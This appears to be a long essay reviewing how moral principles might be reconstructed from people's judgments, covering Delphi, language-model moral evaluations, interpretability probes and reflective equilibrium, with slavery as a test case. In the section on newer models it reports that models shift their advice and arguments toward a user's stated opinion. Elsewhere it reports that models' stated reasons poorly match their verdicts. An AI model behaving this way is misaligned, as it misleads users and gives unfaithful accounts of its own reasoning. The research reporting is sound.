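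Stated reasons are express principles, and most people in the trolley studies couldn't explain judgments that followed the distinction between means and side effects. A method that relied only on their explanations would miss the distinction, while one that relied only on their choices might find it but describe it wrongly. Using both seems better than using either alone, particularly where they disagree, since those disagreements show researchers which judgments to examine more closely.

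To find out whether people reward length itself, a researcher could write pairs of answers that contain the same information and differ only in length, then see which ones people choose. This is the method of minimal pairs again, and it resembles how Agrawal and colleagues tested their results about criminals and children on new participants. Researchers have mostly not tested extracted constitutions this way. A principle that passed would at least identify something that changes people's choices, though the experiment would not show whether people follow a rule about it or merely react to it.

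The data also limit which principles any of these methods can find. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text by a small number of active features, many of which a person can name. They distinguish the preferences a dataset could reveal from those people expressed in it. If both answers in every pair are equally honest, the choices can't show how much anyone cares about honesty. In seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preferences the method could detect. Such a short list doesn't show that people's values are simple, because the answers they saw may have differed in only a few ways.

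## Neural networks trained on moral judgments and text

Most of the algorithms above can only find principles about features that somebody has recorded. A neural network trained on ordinary sentences does not have this limit, because it can respond to anything a sentence describes, but nobody can identify principles by inspecting its parameters. A network that predicts people's verdicts may have recovered the principles behind them or learned which words usually go with which verdicts.

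### Delphi

The best-known attempt to teach a network morality from examples is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came from online workers in the United States, most of them white and educated. A user types a short description and gets a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" or "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

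On Norm Bank situations outside its training data, Delphi matched the workers' verdicts 92.8% of the time. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports lower figures for general-purpose models, such as 60.2% for GPT-3 (2020) and 79.5% for GPT-4 (2023). Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned how these workers label situations. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples.

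Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on 0.1% of the examples, or fewer than 2,000 judgments, and training on the full set raised this only to 93.2%. The original language model must therefore have learned from other text most of what the test requires. Most of the test cases are probably also easy, and a high score on easy cases reveals little about the principles people apply to hard ones.

Changing a detail of a situation is a more demanding test. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple ones. According to Delphi, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. When added context moved people's judgments, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. Delphi therefore responds to more than the word "killing", but it might have learned that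 saving a child excuses most things without representing cause and effect.

Some of Delphi's mistakes suggest that it had not recovered even simple principles. Users of a public demonstration found errors on questions such as "mass genocide for greater good", which an ordinary rule against killing would settle. Jiang and colleagues then built a hybrid system that breaks a question into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from explicit principles such as "do not kill" and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. They would have had less need to add that rule by hand if Delphi had reliably learned that killing is wrong.

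Wording also affects the models' verdicts. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, and Delphi rejected 1.3% of the resulting statements, most often for groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" a right instead of "have" it, the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since "poor people have the right to own property" could be a claim about the law in some country. A changed verdict is harder to excuse when the rewording leaves the moral content the same. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) cites a 2022 study by Joshua Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed language models' ethical verdicts with rewordings of this kind.

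Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to a procedure Rawls outlined in 1951, in which a philosopher looks for common patterns in many people's judgments. Rawls wanted the procedure to produce principles and counted only considered judgments, whereas Delphi's training produced 11 billion numerical parameters from data that included both hasty and careful judgments. The Norm Bank also mixes morality with etiquette, so Delphi calls throwing a meatball "rude" in the same way that it calls killing a bear "wrong". Jiang and colleagues defend this by citing psychologists who doubt that the two are distinct. If Dwyer is right that toddlers already treat them differently, Delphi's training left out a distinction that a moral grammar is supposed to explain.

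Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that a system that answers "it's wrong" is passing moral judgment, whatever its designers call it, and that pooling workers' reactions to short phrases does not produce an ethical view. Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi is descriptive because it predicts what the participants would say, and that they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They also concede that some value-laden choices were unavoidable, and they want explicit principles of justice to correct the biases that a model learns from crowds.

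This answers the first objection better than the second, because a network trained on pooled verdicts, like any pooled model, may not fit any individual. The morality it learns is also fairly specific to a culture. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's principles resemble liberal Western ones, which rank autonomy above community and divinity.

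### Changing one feature at a time

Several researchers have tested general-purpose language models with minimal pairs, as linguists would. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken and colleagues (2024) used a causal template to generate versions of the same story that differed in a single feature. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, summarises the results for GPT-4 and Claude 2 (both 2023). Like people, both models judged harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect, and distinguished harm that would have happened anyway from harm that would not. Fränken and colleagues found no clear effect of whether the harm came from action or omission.

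This looks like the principle of double effect, but the wording of the stories labeled each harm as a means or a side effect. In one, an exhibition closes a public space "as a means to" raising interest in art. In another, a new records system upsets elderly patients "as a side effect of" saving time. In Mikhail's model, the listener's hardest job is working out which harms are means, and the labels make that unnecessary. A neural network could get the right pattern by treating "as a means to" as a bad sign. The original trolley cases don't contain such labels, but they are too familiar from philosophical writing, so a convincing test would need new stories without the labels.

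*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, provides the clearest evidence on the distinction between action and omission. It compares 285 Americans with chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome, the chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse their advice.

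A preference for inaction, which Cushman and colleagues found in people, might be a moral principle, but a preference for the word "no" can't be. A linguist would attribute a person's preference for "no" to performance. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. If so, the chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what the underlying model learned about morality from text.

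Rule-breaking is another test, because someone who understands a rule's purpose can tell when it doesn't apply. Zhijing Jin and colleagues collected people's judgments about when it is acceptable to break rules such as not cutting in line. According to MINT Lab, the models they tested in 2022 relied heavily on the literal rule and on associations with particular words, with a correlation of 0.90 for some keywords. In 2023 Joseph Kwon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine combined GPT-4 with features drawn from theories of moral psychology. Their system scored 84 out of 100 on the same cases, 20 points above the previous best. Some of that gain may reflect a stronger language model, but it fits the idea that a network can recognise the relevant features when someone supplies a theory of what to look for.

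In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on the Moral Machine's dilemmas about who should survive. MINT Lab reports that they found no strong evidence of "language inequality", in which how closely a model matches human preferences depends on how widely the language is spoken. This doesn't show that a model adopts the morality of each language's speakers, since a model with much the same preferences in every language could still match each population about equally well.

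*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, by Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), covers 52 models. Larger models tended to be closer to human preferences, but many exaggerated them. The study measures a preference by how much a feature changes a character's chance of being spared. Where people's figure was about 0.6, GPT-4's was above 0.9. In choices between a human and a pet, for example, 0.6 means sparing the human 80% of the time, and 0.9 means 95%. A model like this would agree with the majority in every case and still overstate how strongly people feel. But the human figure pools people who disagree, so a single consistent person could look just as extreme as GPT-4.

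### Dilemmas that divide people

The same problem affects the largest recent comparison on real dilemmas. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Because models may have memorised the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the rewrites it no longer identified as forum posts.

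They then asked ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini (2024 and early 2025), for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The match was good when at least 90% of people agreed, but the gap was about 34 points when people were almost evenly split.

Much of this decline follows from the arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 5 points off when 95% of people agreed and 50 points off when they were evenly split. A person with settled principles would do the same. The result therefore shows that one model can't represent a crowd's range of views, which matters if millions of people ask it for advice. The model could still have principles, and some people in the crowd could share them.

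Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that models and people gave into 60 values, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those the models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values that people had invoked on similar topics, the average gap between the models' verdicts and people's fell to 8 points, from 22 for a mixture of models. On 300 further dilemmas it fell from 24 points to 11. Part of the improvement may come simply from varying the values in the prompt, because this tends to split a model's verdicts, and people's verdicts on the disputed dilemmas are also split.

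*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a test from economics to check whether each model's moral choices are consistent enough to come from one stable ranking. For example, a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. The models behaved as if nearly stable principles guided them, and they resembled one another. The study warns against treating this resemblance as evidence of a universal moral faculty, because it probably comes from the models' shared training text.

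### Two meanings of moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues argue that models should be evaluated for moral competence as well as moral performance. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing such outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

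This distinction differs from the linguist's because Haas and colleagues use "competence" for an achievement, which a person with an appalling moral code would lack. In the linguist's sense, that person has as much competence as anyone else. A model with a stable system of bad principles could likewise be competent in the linguist's sense but not in Haas and colleagues' sense.

The main obstacle to testing for competence is the "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that a language model's design does not guarantee that the process producing a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer gives.

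Haas and colleagues propose tests similar to the linguist's method. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May works, describes three kinds. The first uses cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data and that invite a wrong association, such as a man donating sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. An answer could reasonably raise the confusion of family roles, but an objection to incest would show that the model had matched the case to a superficially similar one. The second repeats a question in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The third changes relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, a lie to a spouse is less objectionable if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week is irrelevant.

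May doubts that current systems would pass, though he thinks future ones might. A fourth problem is that norms differ between cultures. There is no clever test for this, and Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

Such tests can expose particular shortcuts, and a model that passes many of these tests is less likely to fail on an unfamiliar case. But they can't prove that a model reasons as people do, just as verdicts alone couldn't settle the dispute between Mikhail and Greene.

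Few researchers had run tests like these. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethical abilities. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for a justification, 28 checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In almost every paper, the relevant facts were clear from the story. Snoswell and colleagues found one exception, in which a model had to pick out the moral facts from a raw stream of information.

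### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues tested whether such tidy stories make models look better than they are. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published stories. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. They said which answer better identified the morally important features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and noticed missing information, but they did not judge the verdicts.

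No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five, and four models did better at identifying the important features. The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details and little moral language. On these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people at identifying important features, and no model did better. Claude's score implies that judges preferred its answer over the human one about 41% of the time, compared with about 53% in the first experiment.

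Any of three differences between the experiments might explain the reversal: the new stories were noisier, used fewer loaded words, and could not have appeared in the training data. The researchers also chose the "human" answer as the best of several. The judges didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to ordinary people's, which may mean that philosophers are no better at the task or that the judges could not recognise a better answer.

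Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise separately in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They took 1,000 stories and added an unrelated emotional anecdote, extra details, or an old chat, none of which should make a moral difference. They then asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of each story with and without the additions. The number of features changed, but their content stayed much the same. This contradicts the pessimistic reading of the 2025 experiment, either because noise had not caused the trouble there or because newer models handle noise better.

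However, the measurement is fairly coarse. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, and such programs can miss the difference that decides a case. A model that listed the same stock values for every story would also look stable, so the result depends on the similarity threshold the researchers chose.

A stable list of considerations doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) gave models emotional text unrelated to the case. In ambiguous scenarios, the probability of choosing an action changed by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On situations from Delphi's Norm Bank, verdicts shifted by 6 to 48 points. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional anecdotes from this study. Perhaps the anecdotes influence a model's decision without affecting the considerations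 it lists, as physical contact influenced people who then rejected it as a reason. But the two studies used different cases and tasks, so nobody has shown this happening within one model.

### Conversations with newer models

Haas and several DeepMind colleagues ran some of the proposed tests on four leading models from 2025 and early 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), they simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user described one of 200 dilemmas, raised a point on each side, and asked what to do. Another model rated each answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

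| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| Small talk about the weather | No significant effect |
| A new fact that bears on the case | Moved the advice in the expected direction, though Claude barely moved towards acting in dilemmas about AI agents |
| The two points in the opposite order | Reversed the advice in 13–22% of cases |
| The two points in separate messages instead of one | Reversed it in 10–24% of cases |
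| The user's own opinion, stated early | Moved it 2–6.5% of the scale towards the user for GPT and Gemini; no significant effect for Claude |

The models therefore ignored one obviously irrelevant detail and responded to relevant ones, as a principled judge would. The effect of order appeared mainly when the two points came in separate messages, and the later point counted for more. Some of the reversals may be noise, since each conversation ran only once and the rating model exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time.

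Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on order to one that answers 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. By that standard, human reasoning fails too, because philosophers' ratings of Switch depended on what they had just read. Competence in Haas's sense requires resisting such influences, but in the linguist's sense, a model or a person could be competent while applying a consistent set of principles unreliably.

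The user's opinion had a more troubling effect. It changed the models' arguments as well as their advice, and they more often used language that excused what the user wanted to do. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. The average shift was small, but in individual cases it reached three-quarters of the scale. An engineer who tried to infer a model's principles from its stated reasons would partly be inferring the user's views.

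### Moral information inside a network

Researchers can record and change every internal signal in a neural network, which they can't do with a person. They often begin with a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property of a sentence from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes work by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who found a "moral direction" in these numbers. The position of a phrase such as "kill people" or "help people" along this direction corresponds well with how people rate the act. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can also identify categories such as care and fairness, particularly in a network's middle layers.

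A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to reach a verdict. The probe might also be detecting something that is only correlated with morality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests this possibility with sentences that vary in both morality and grammar. People mostly judge the two separately. They rated "I took the elevator instead of climbing the stairs" 9.57 for grammar and 1.10 for morality, and a version with at least four errors −6.98 and 0.17. Some models conflate different kinds of good, so a direction that seems to represent morality may partly represent goodness in general.

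*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses minimal pairs to test the components of 14 models. The researchers copy a component's output from one prompt into another and see whether the moral answer changes. If it does, the component affects the answer, which a probe can't show. But the component might be responding to moral content, to any judgment about what one should do, or to the word "morally". The researchers therefore added sentences about prudence, etiquette, beauty and evidence that also end in "is morally". These pairs are less closely matched than the moral ones, differing by an average of 7.7 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 4.2. The first estimates were also too high because the researchers had chosen the components using the same sentences, so they retested them on new ones.

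Researchers who found a component that registers harm would still be far from finding a moral principle. To find the principle of double effect, they would need to identify a signal that differs between Ned's story and Oscar's, and show that switching it reverses the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* concludes that current methods can trace some causes of a model's answers but can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

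### Whether models can state their own rules

Asking the model would be simpler, and models are good at naming moral considerations. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts write more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. According to MINT Lab, models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this test was unfair, because an ordinary answer leaves out much that a model could have mentioned. They asked models to write their own lists of criteria, as the experts had.

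| Model | Share of experts' points in the model's own list | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have much more moral knowledge than their answers show. They are probably right, but the last row suggests that models can identify the considerations people raise much more easily than they can reason from them. A small model from 2024 listed nearly as many of the experts' points as the best models did, but made much less use of them.

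Stated principles also predict a model's verdicts poorly. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. MINT Lab reports that the models' abstract values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons that more than 50 models gave for their answers to 640 trolley problems. The models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards, so at least one set of reasons must be a poor guide to what produced the verdicts.

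This resembles the gap between operative and express principles in people, but researchers can create a model's operative principle themselves. In a 2025 study, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices between things such as apartments and holidays. The choices followed randomly chosen weights, such as how much ceiling height matters compared with price, which the training never stated. When asked afterwards how much each feature mattered, the models answered fairly accurately, and their accuracy improved with practice.

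The same method would work for moral rules. Researchers could train a model on verdicts that follow an invented principle that no philosopher has written about, then ask the model to state the principle. Since they would know the right answer, they could measure how far to trust such reports, which no one can do directly with people.

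## Whether the reconstructed principles should guide an AI system

Even if one of these methods gave an engineer a complete and correct list of the principles behind a community's moral judgments, the engineer would still have to decide whether an AI system should act on them. Linguists don't face this decision, because the settled usage of English speakers determines what counts as English. Speakers once said "thou goest" and now say "you go", and it makes no sense to ask which generation was right. But many communities have agreed that some people may own others, and their agreement didn't make slavery morally permissible.

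The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this objection to Rawls's comparison in a 1973 review. In his commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Prinz adds that people treat moral differences differently from grammatical ones. Each side in a moral conflict thinks that only its own values are acceptable, but nobody has gone to war over whether nouns should come before adjectives. Both sides could be wrong to think that their dispute has a correct answer, but a system that treated a dispute about abortion as a difference of dialect would describe it in a way that neither side accepts.

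Mikhail replies to Nagel that speakers can be wrong about their language too, because performance differs from competence. Almost everyone rejects the nested sentence about the cat, the dog and the man, yet the rules of English permit it. This shows that a community can misapply its own rules, but Nagel is worried about communities whose rules are bad. Removing every slip from what English speakers say would leave correct English, but doing the same to slaveholders' judgments would leave a more consistent defence of slavery.

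### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls thought that moral theory should do more than describe people's judgments. He used considered judgments as data but allowed principles to correct them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains how this works in his 1973 essay *The Original Position*.

A person seeking reflective equilibrium starts with moral convictions, some firmer than others. Dworkin suggests that most people are surer that a state may not execute its own innocent citizens than that it may not kill innocent foreign civilians in war. The person then looks for principles that explain these convictions and give guidance on questions the convictions don't settle, such as whether great inequalities of wealth are unjust. If a principle conflicts with a conviction, the person weighs how sure they are of each and may revise either one. Any conviction, however firm, may later be revised. The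 person reaches reflective equilibrium when they are as satisfied with the fit between principles and convictions as they can reasonably expect to be.

However, principles that fit the judgments must also, as Dworkin says, "support, and not merely account for" them. Suppose a researcher discovers that a set of familiar moral convictions serves to keep one class in power. "Judge in whatever way favours this class" might then predict the convictions perfectly, and so be descriptively adequate. But nobody would adopt it as a principle of justice. The discovery would make people doubt the convictions, unless a more respectable principle also explained them.

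Hauser and colleagues describe an American Medical Association policy that lets doctors withdraw life support from a dying patient but not give a lethal overdose. The policy fits the action principle, which treats harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions. The philosopher James Rachels questioned that principle with a minimal pair of stories. In one, an uncle who wants his nephew's inheritance drowns the boy in the bath, and in the other he lets the boy drown. Most people think the uncle is just as bad in both. Someone who agrees must give up the action principle, restrict it, or find a relevant difference between the uncle and the doctor.

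The pair is a good reason to reconsider the principle but doesn't refute it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1988 that a feature can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in another. Greene and colleagues' results have this pattern, since personal force affected people's ratings only when the harm was a means. Hauser and colleagues recommend neither obeying nor ignoring intuitions. They think knowing where an intuition comes from will help people decide what policy to adopt.

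### Does revision break the parallel with linguistics?

Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, warns that Rawls's accounts of reflective equilibrium differ. One difference is between a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that already come close to their judgments and resolves small discrepancies. In the wide version, the person considers every plausible set of principles and the philosophical arguments for each, and may end up with very different judgments.

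Norman Daniels argued in *On Some Methods of Ethics and Linguistics* (1980) that only the narrow version of reflective equilibrium resembles linguistics. In the wide version, a person also considers background theories, such as a view of what persons are or what morality is for, and may give up a firm conviction because of them. Linguists don't try to change native speakers' sense of what sounds right.

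Mikhail replies that Daniels deliberately left psychology out of wide reflective equilibrium, whereas Rawls's version was partly psychological. A defender can add that linguists also overrule verdicts on theoretical grounds, as they did with the nested sentence. But linguists only reclassified that verdict, and speakers don't have to react to the sentence any differently. Someone who decides that the action principle is mistaken is supposed to start treating patients differently. Daniels is therefore right about revision, but an engineer could still use the linguist's method to find out which principles people use. The engineer would then need another method to decide which to keep.

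### Dworkin's two models

Dworkin asked what intuitions would have to be for reflective equilibrium to make sense. On the natural model, they are evidence of moral facts that exist independently of anyone's opinion, and a philosopher works like a naturalist who reconstructs an animal from a few of its bones. On the constructive model, the philosopher is like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves an animal to fit them, whether or not such an animal ever existed. On this model, philosophers seek a fit because people who exercise power over others should act on principles they can state publicly and apply consistently.

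The natural and constructive models differ on how to treat a firm intuition that no known principle can explain. Under the natural model, a person may keep it and assume that someone will find the explanation later, as an astronomer keeps a reliable observation that current theory can't explain. Under the constructive model, an official must not act on it, because the people affected would have no principle to examine. Reflective equilibrium requires principles and judgments to fit together now, so Dworkin concluded that it belongs with the constructive model.

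Mikhail (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin and the Distinction between I-Morality and E-Morality*, notes that Dworkin was one of the few early readers of Rawls who showed any enthusiasm for the linguistic analogy. But Mikhail thinks neither model describes what Rawls was doing. A speaker's verdict on "than Joe's" is evidence of the grammar in that speaker's head. It is not evidence of grammatical facts that exist independently of all speakers, or material for inventing a language. On Mikhail's reading, moral intuitions are likewise evidence about the mind.

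Mikhail makes a good case for his reading of Rawls, and Dworkin himself remarks that Rawls describes his moral theory as a type of psychology. But this reading doesn't help the engineer much. If intuitions are evidence only about the mind, even a perfect theory of them gives no reason to act on them, so the engineer still has to answer something like Dworkin's question.

The constructive model suits a system that decides who receives a public benefit, because applicants can check whether the system treated similar cases alike. But if engineers required every principle to be publicly stated and defended, they might discard the distinction between Ned and Oscar merely because most people who draw it can't explain it. Under the natural model, they would keep the distinction for now and treat the cases as uncertain.

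### When an explanation undermines a judgment

The philosopher Peter Singer objected in 1974 that reflective equilibrium gives intuitions too much authority. He argued that many of them are probably left over from abandoned religions, or from customs that once helped a group survive. In 2005 he extended the argument to the trolley cases. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, which would explain why pushing a man provokes an alarm that throwing a switch does not. Singer argued that this history gives us no reason to think pushing is morally worse.

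Explaining what causes a judgment doesn't automatically discredit it. Evolution also explains why people can see cliffs, and they are right to trust what they see. To undermine a moral judgment, Singer needs to show that its cause has nothing to do with what makes acts right or wrong. He also has to defend his own starting point, because the concern for others that makes five deaths seem worse than one presumably evolved too. Singer thinks reason independently supports this judgment, but a defender of double effect can say the same about the judgment that it is wrong to use people as a means.

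His argument is more persuasive as a step within reflective equilibrium than as a replacement for it. Dworkin's example of class power already works this way, since learning what caused a conviction gives people a reason to give it up. Prinz's commentary may provide another example. He suggests that rules against killing first protected only members of the group, because attacks on outsiders often went unpunished. If he is right, people's weaker concern for distant strangers began because outsiders often couldn't retaliate, which few people would accept as a reason why strangers matter less.

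Internal theories, which describe how people reach their judgments, can help engineers decide whether an intuition should guide a machine. An external theory may be enough to predict what people will say about pushing a man off a bridge, but it helps engineers to know whether people are responding to the muscular force or to the use of the man's body, and a list of verdicts doesn't reveal that.

### Learning one's own principles

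People who discover their own moral principles may start to judge differently, unlike linguists who discover a rule of grammar. Hauser and colleagues suspect that this happens. They say that, if they are right, the moral faculty is more open to influence from conscious thought than the language faculty is.

Prinz thinks people can acquire new values at any age, citing religious conversion, feminist consciousness-raising, and a drift towards conservative views with age. By contrast, adults usually find a second language hard to learn. Hauser and colleagues reply that nobody has systematically compared how people learn a first and a second morality. That is a fair point about the comparison with language, but adults do change their moral views, sometimes because of an argument.

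This raises a difficulty for any system that learns from people. Two people might permit Oscar's act and forbid Ned's without knowing why. Suppose a researcher then explains double effect to both. The first finds it convincing and begins to apply it strictly, even where she used to make exceptions. The second thinks it absurd that a man's life should depend on whether there is a heavy object behind him, and from then on permits both acts. The same explanation has moved them in opposite directions, even though they began with the same operative principle.

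Some respondents in Cushman and colleagues' study had something like the second reaction. They noticed that physical contact had influenced them and rejected it as a reason.

A psychologist who wants to describe someone's existing moral competence should collect their judgments before explaining the principles to them. Judgments made after the explanation seem better for guiding an AI system, because the person knows more by then. But the explanation may have been one-sided, and even philosophers' ratings depend on the order of the cases. A system learning from people's judgments could therefore record what each person judged before and after the explanation, and what they heard in between. It could also present the opposing arguments in different orders to different people. If most of them reach the same view whichever side they hear first, the change looks more like a correction than an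 effect of persuasion.

The difficulty gets worse if the system explains people's principles to them. Suppose it wrongly tells a user that she cares mainly about consequences. She finds this plausible and begins to judge accordingly. When the system trains on her new answers, its predictions improve, and its description of her has become true. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would think the system had learned her values.

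### A learner from an earlier century

Moral change provides a test for any proposal to build AI on people's judgments. A learner trained in 1850 on the judgments of free white adults in the American South would learn that promises are binding and that unprovoked violence is wrong, but also that an owner may sell a child away from her mother. It might predict new judgments from the same people almost perfectly, and more data would only make it more confident.

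Rawls's filters would help a little by excluding slaveholders, who stood to gain from the answer. But most white Southern families owned no slaves, and many of them defended slavery calmly and sincerely. Including everyone's judgments would help more, but perhaps not enough. About a third of people in the slave states were enslaved, so a learner that gave everyone one vote and followed the majority could still have inferred that slavery was acceptable.

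The legal philosopher Matthias Mahlmann, who defends a universal moral grammar, is more hopeful about such cases in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*. He argues that the great political struggles of the past were mostly about who counted as an equal, not whether equals deserve equal treatment. People disputed, for example, whether rights depended on noble birth or whether women were fully human. If he is right, the basic principle was sound all along, and only its application changed.

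This is plausible for part of the history. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and a learner that stored the principle separately from those beliefs could correct them as evidence came in. But "treat equals equally" gives very little guidance until someone decides who the equals are, so a slaveholder could accept it and change nothing. Most of the injustice lay in the criteria for who counted as equal, and the learner of 1850 would have copied those criteria.

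The same society's principles did provide grounds for criticising it. In a speech in 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that Virginia punished enslaved people for dozens of crimes. Its laws therefore treated them as responsible human beings, which defenders of slavery had to deny. Douglass exposed a conflict between two things his opponents accepted, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium would. A learner trained only to predict verdicts would not have been rewarded for detecting the conflict, because it would have learned one rule for punishment and another for ownership, and both would have predicted well.

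The test relies on our already believing that slavery was wrong, so it can't be used to find which of today's common judgments are mistaken. It does show that even very accurate predictions of people's judgments are not evidence that those judgments are right.

### Present judgments as a target

Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to make a similar point, arguing that predicting people's moral verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes. For instance, many people think that division always makes a number smaller, and the system would reproduce that error, even though 8 divided by ½ is 16.

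The comparison with arithmetic is right about prediction, but answers in arithmetic can be checked. Anyone who doubts that eight divided by one half is sixteen can count the halves in eight, so engineers can train a system on correct answers instead of popular ones. There is no agreed set of correct answers about euthanasia. Engineers who depart from what people think about it have to substitute something else, which could easily be their own opinions.

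Present judgments therefore remain a reasonable target for some purposes. A system that advises a hospital on how families will react to a new policy should predict their reactions, mistakes included. Present judgments can also limit what a system does on its own, since an action that nearly everyone condemns is usually a bad idea, and people can at least recognise and dispute the standard. The danger is that a system will treat these judgments as final and resist future reformers like Douglass.

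### Judgments after ideal reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

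A system with this aim might have done better in 1850. Knowing more would have removed many of the false beliefs that people used to justify slavery. But it might not have changed a slaveholder who understood everything and still didn't care. How much people's wishes would converge is also unknown.

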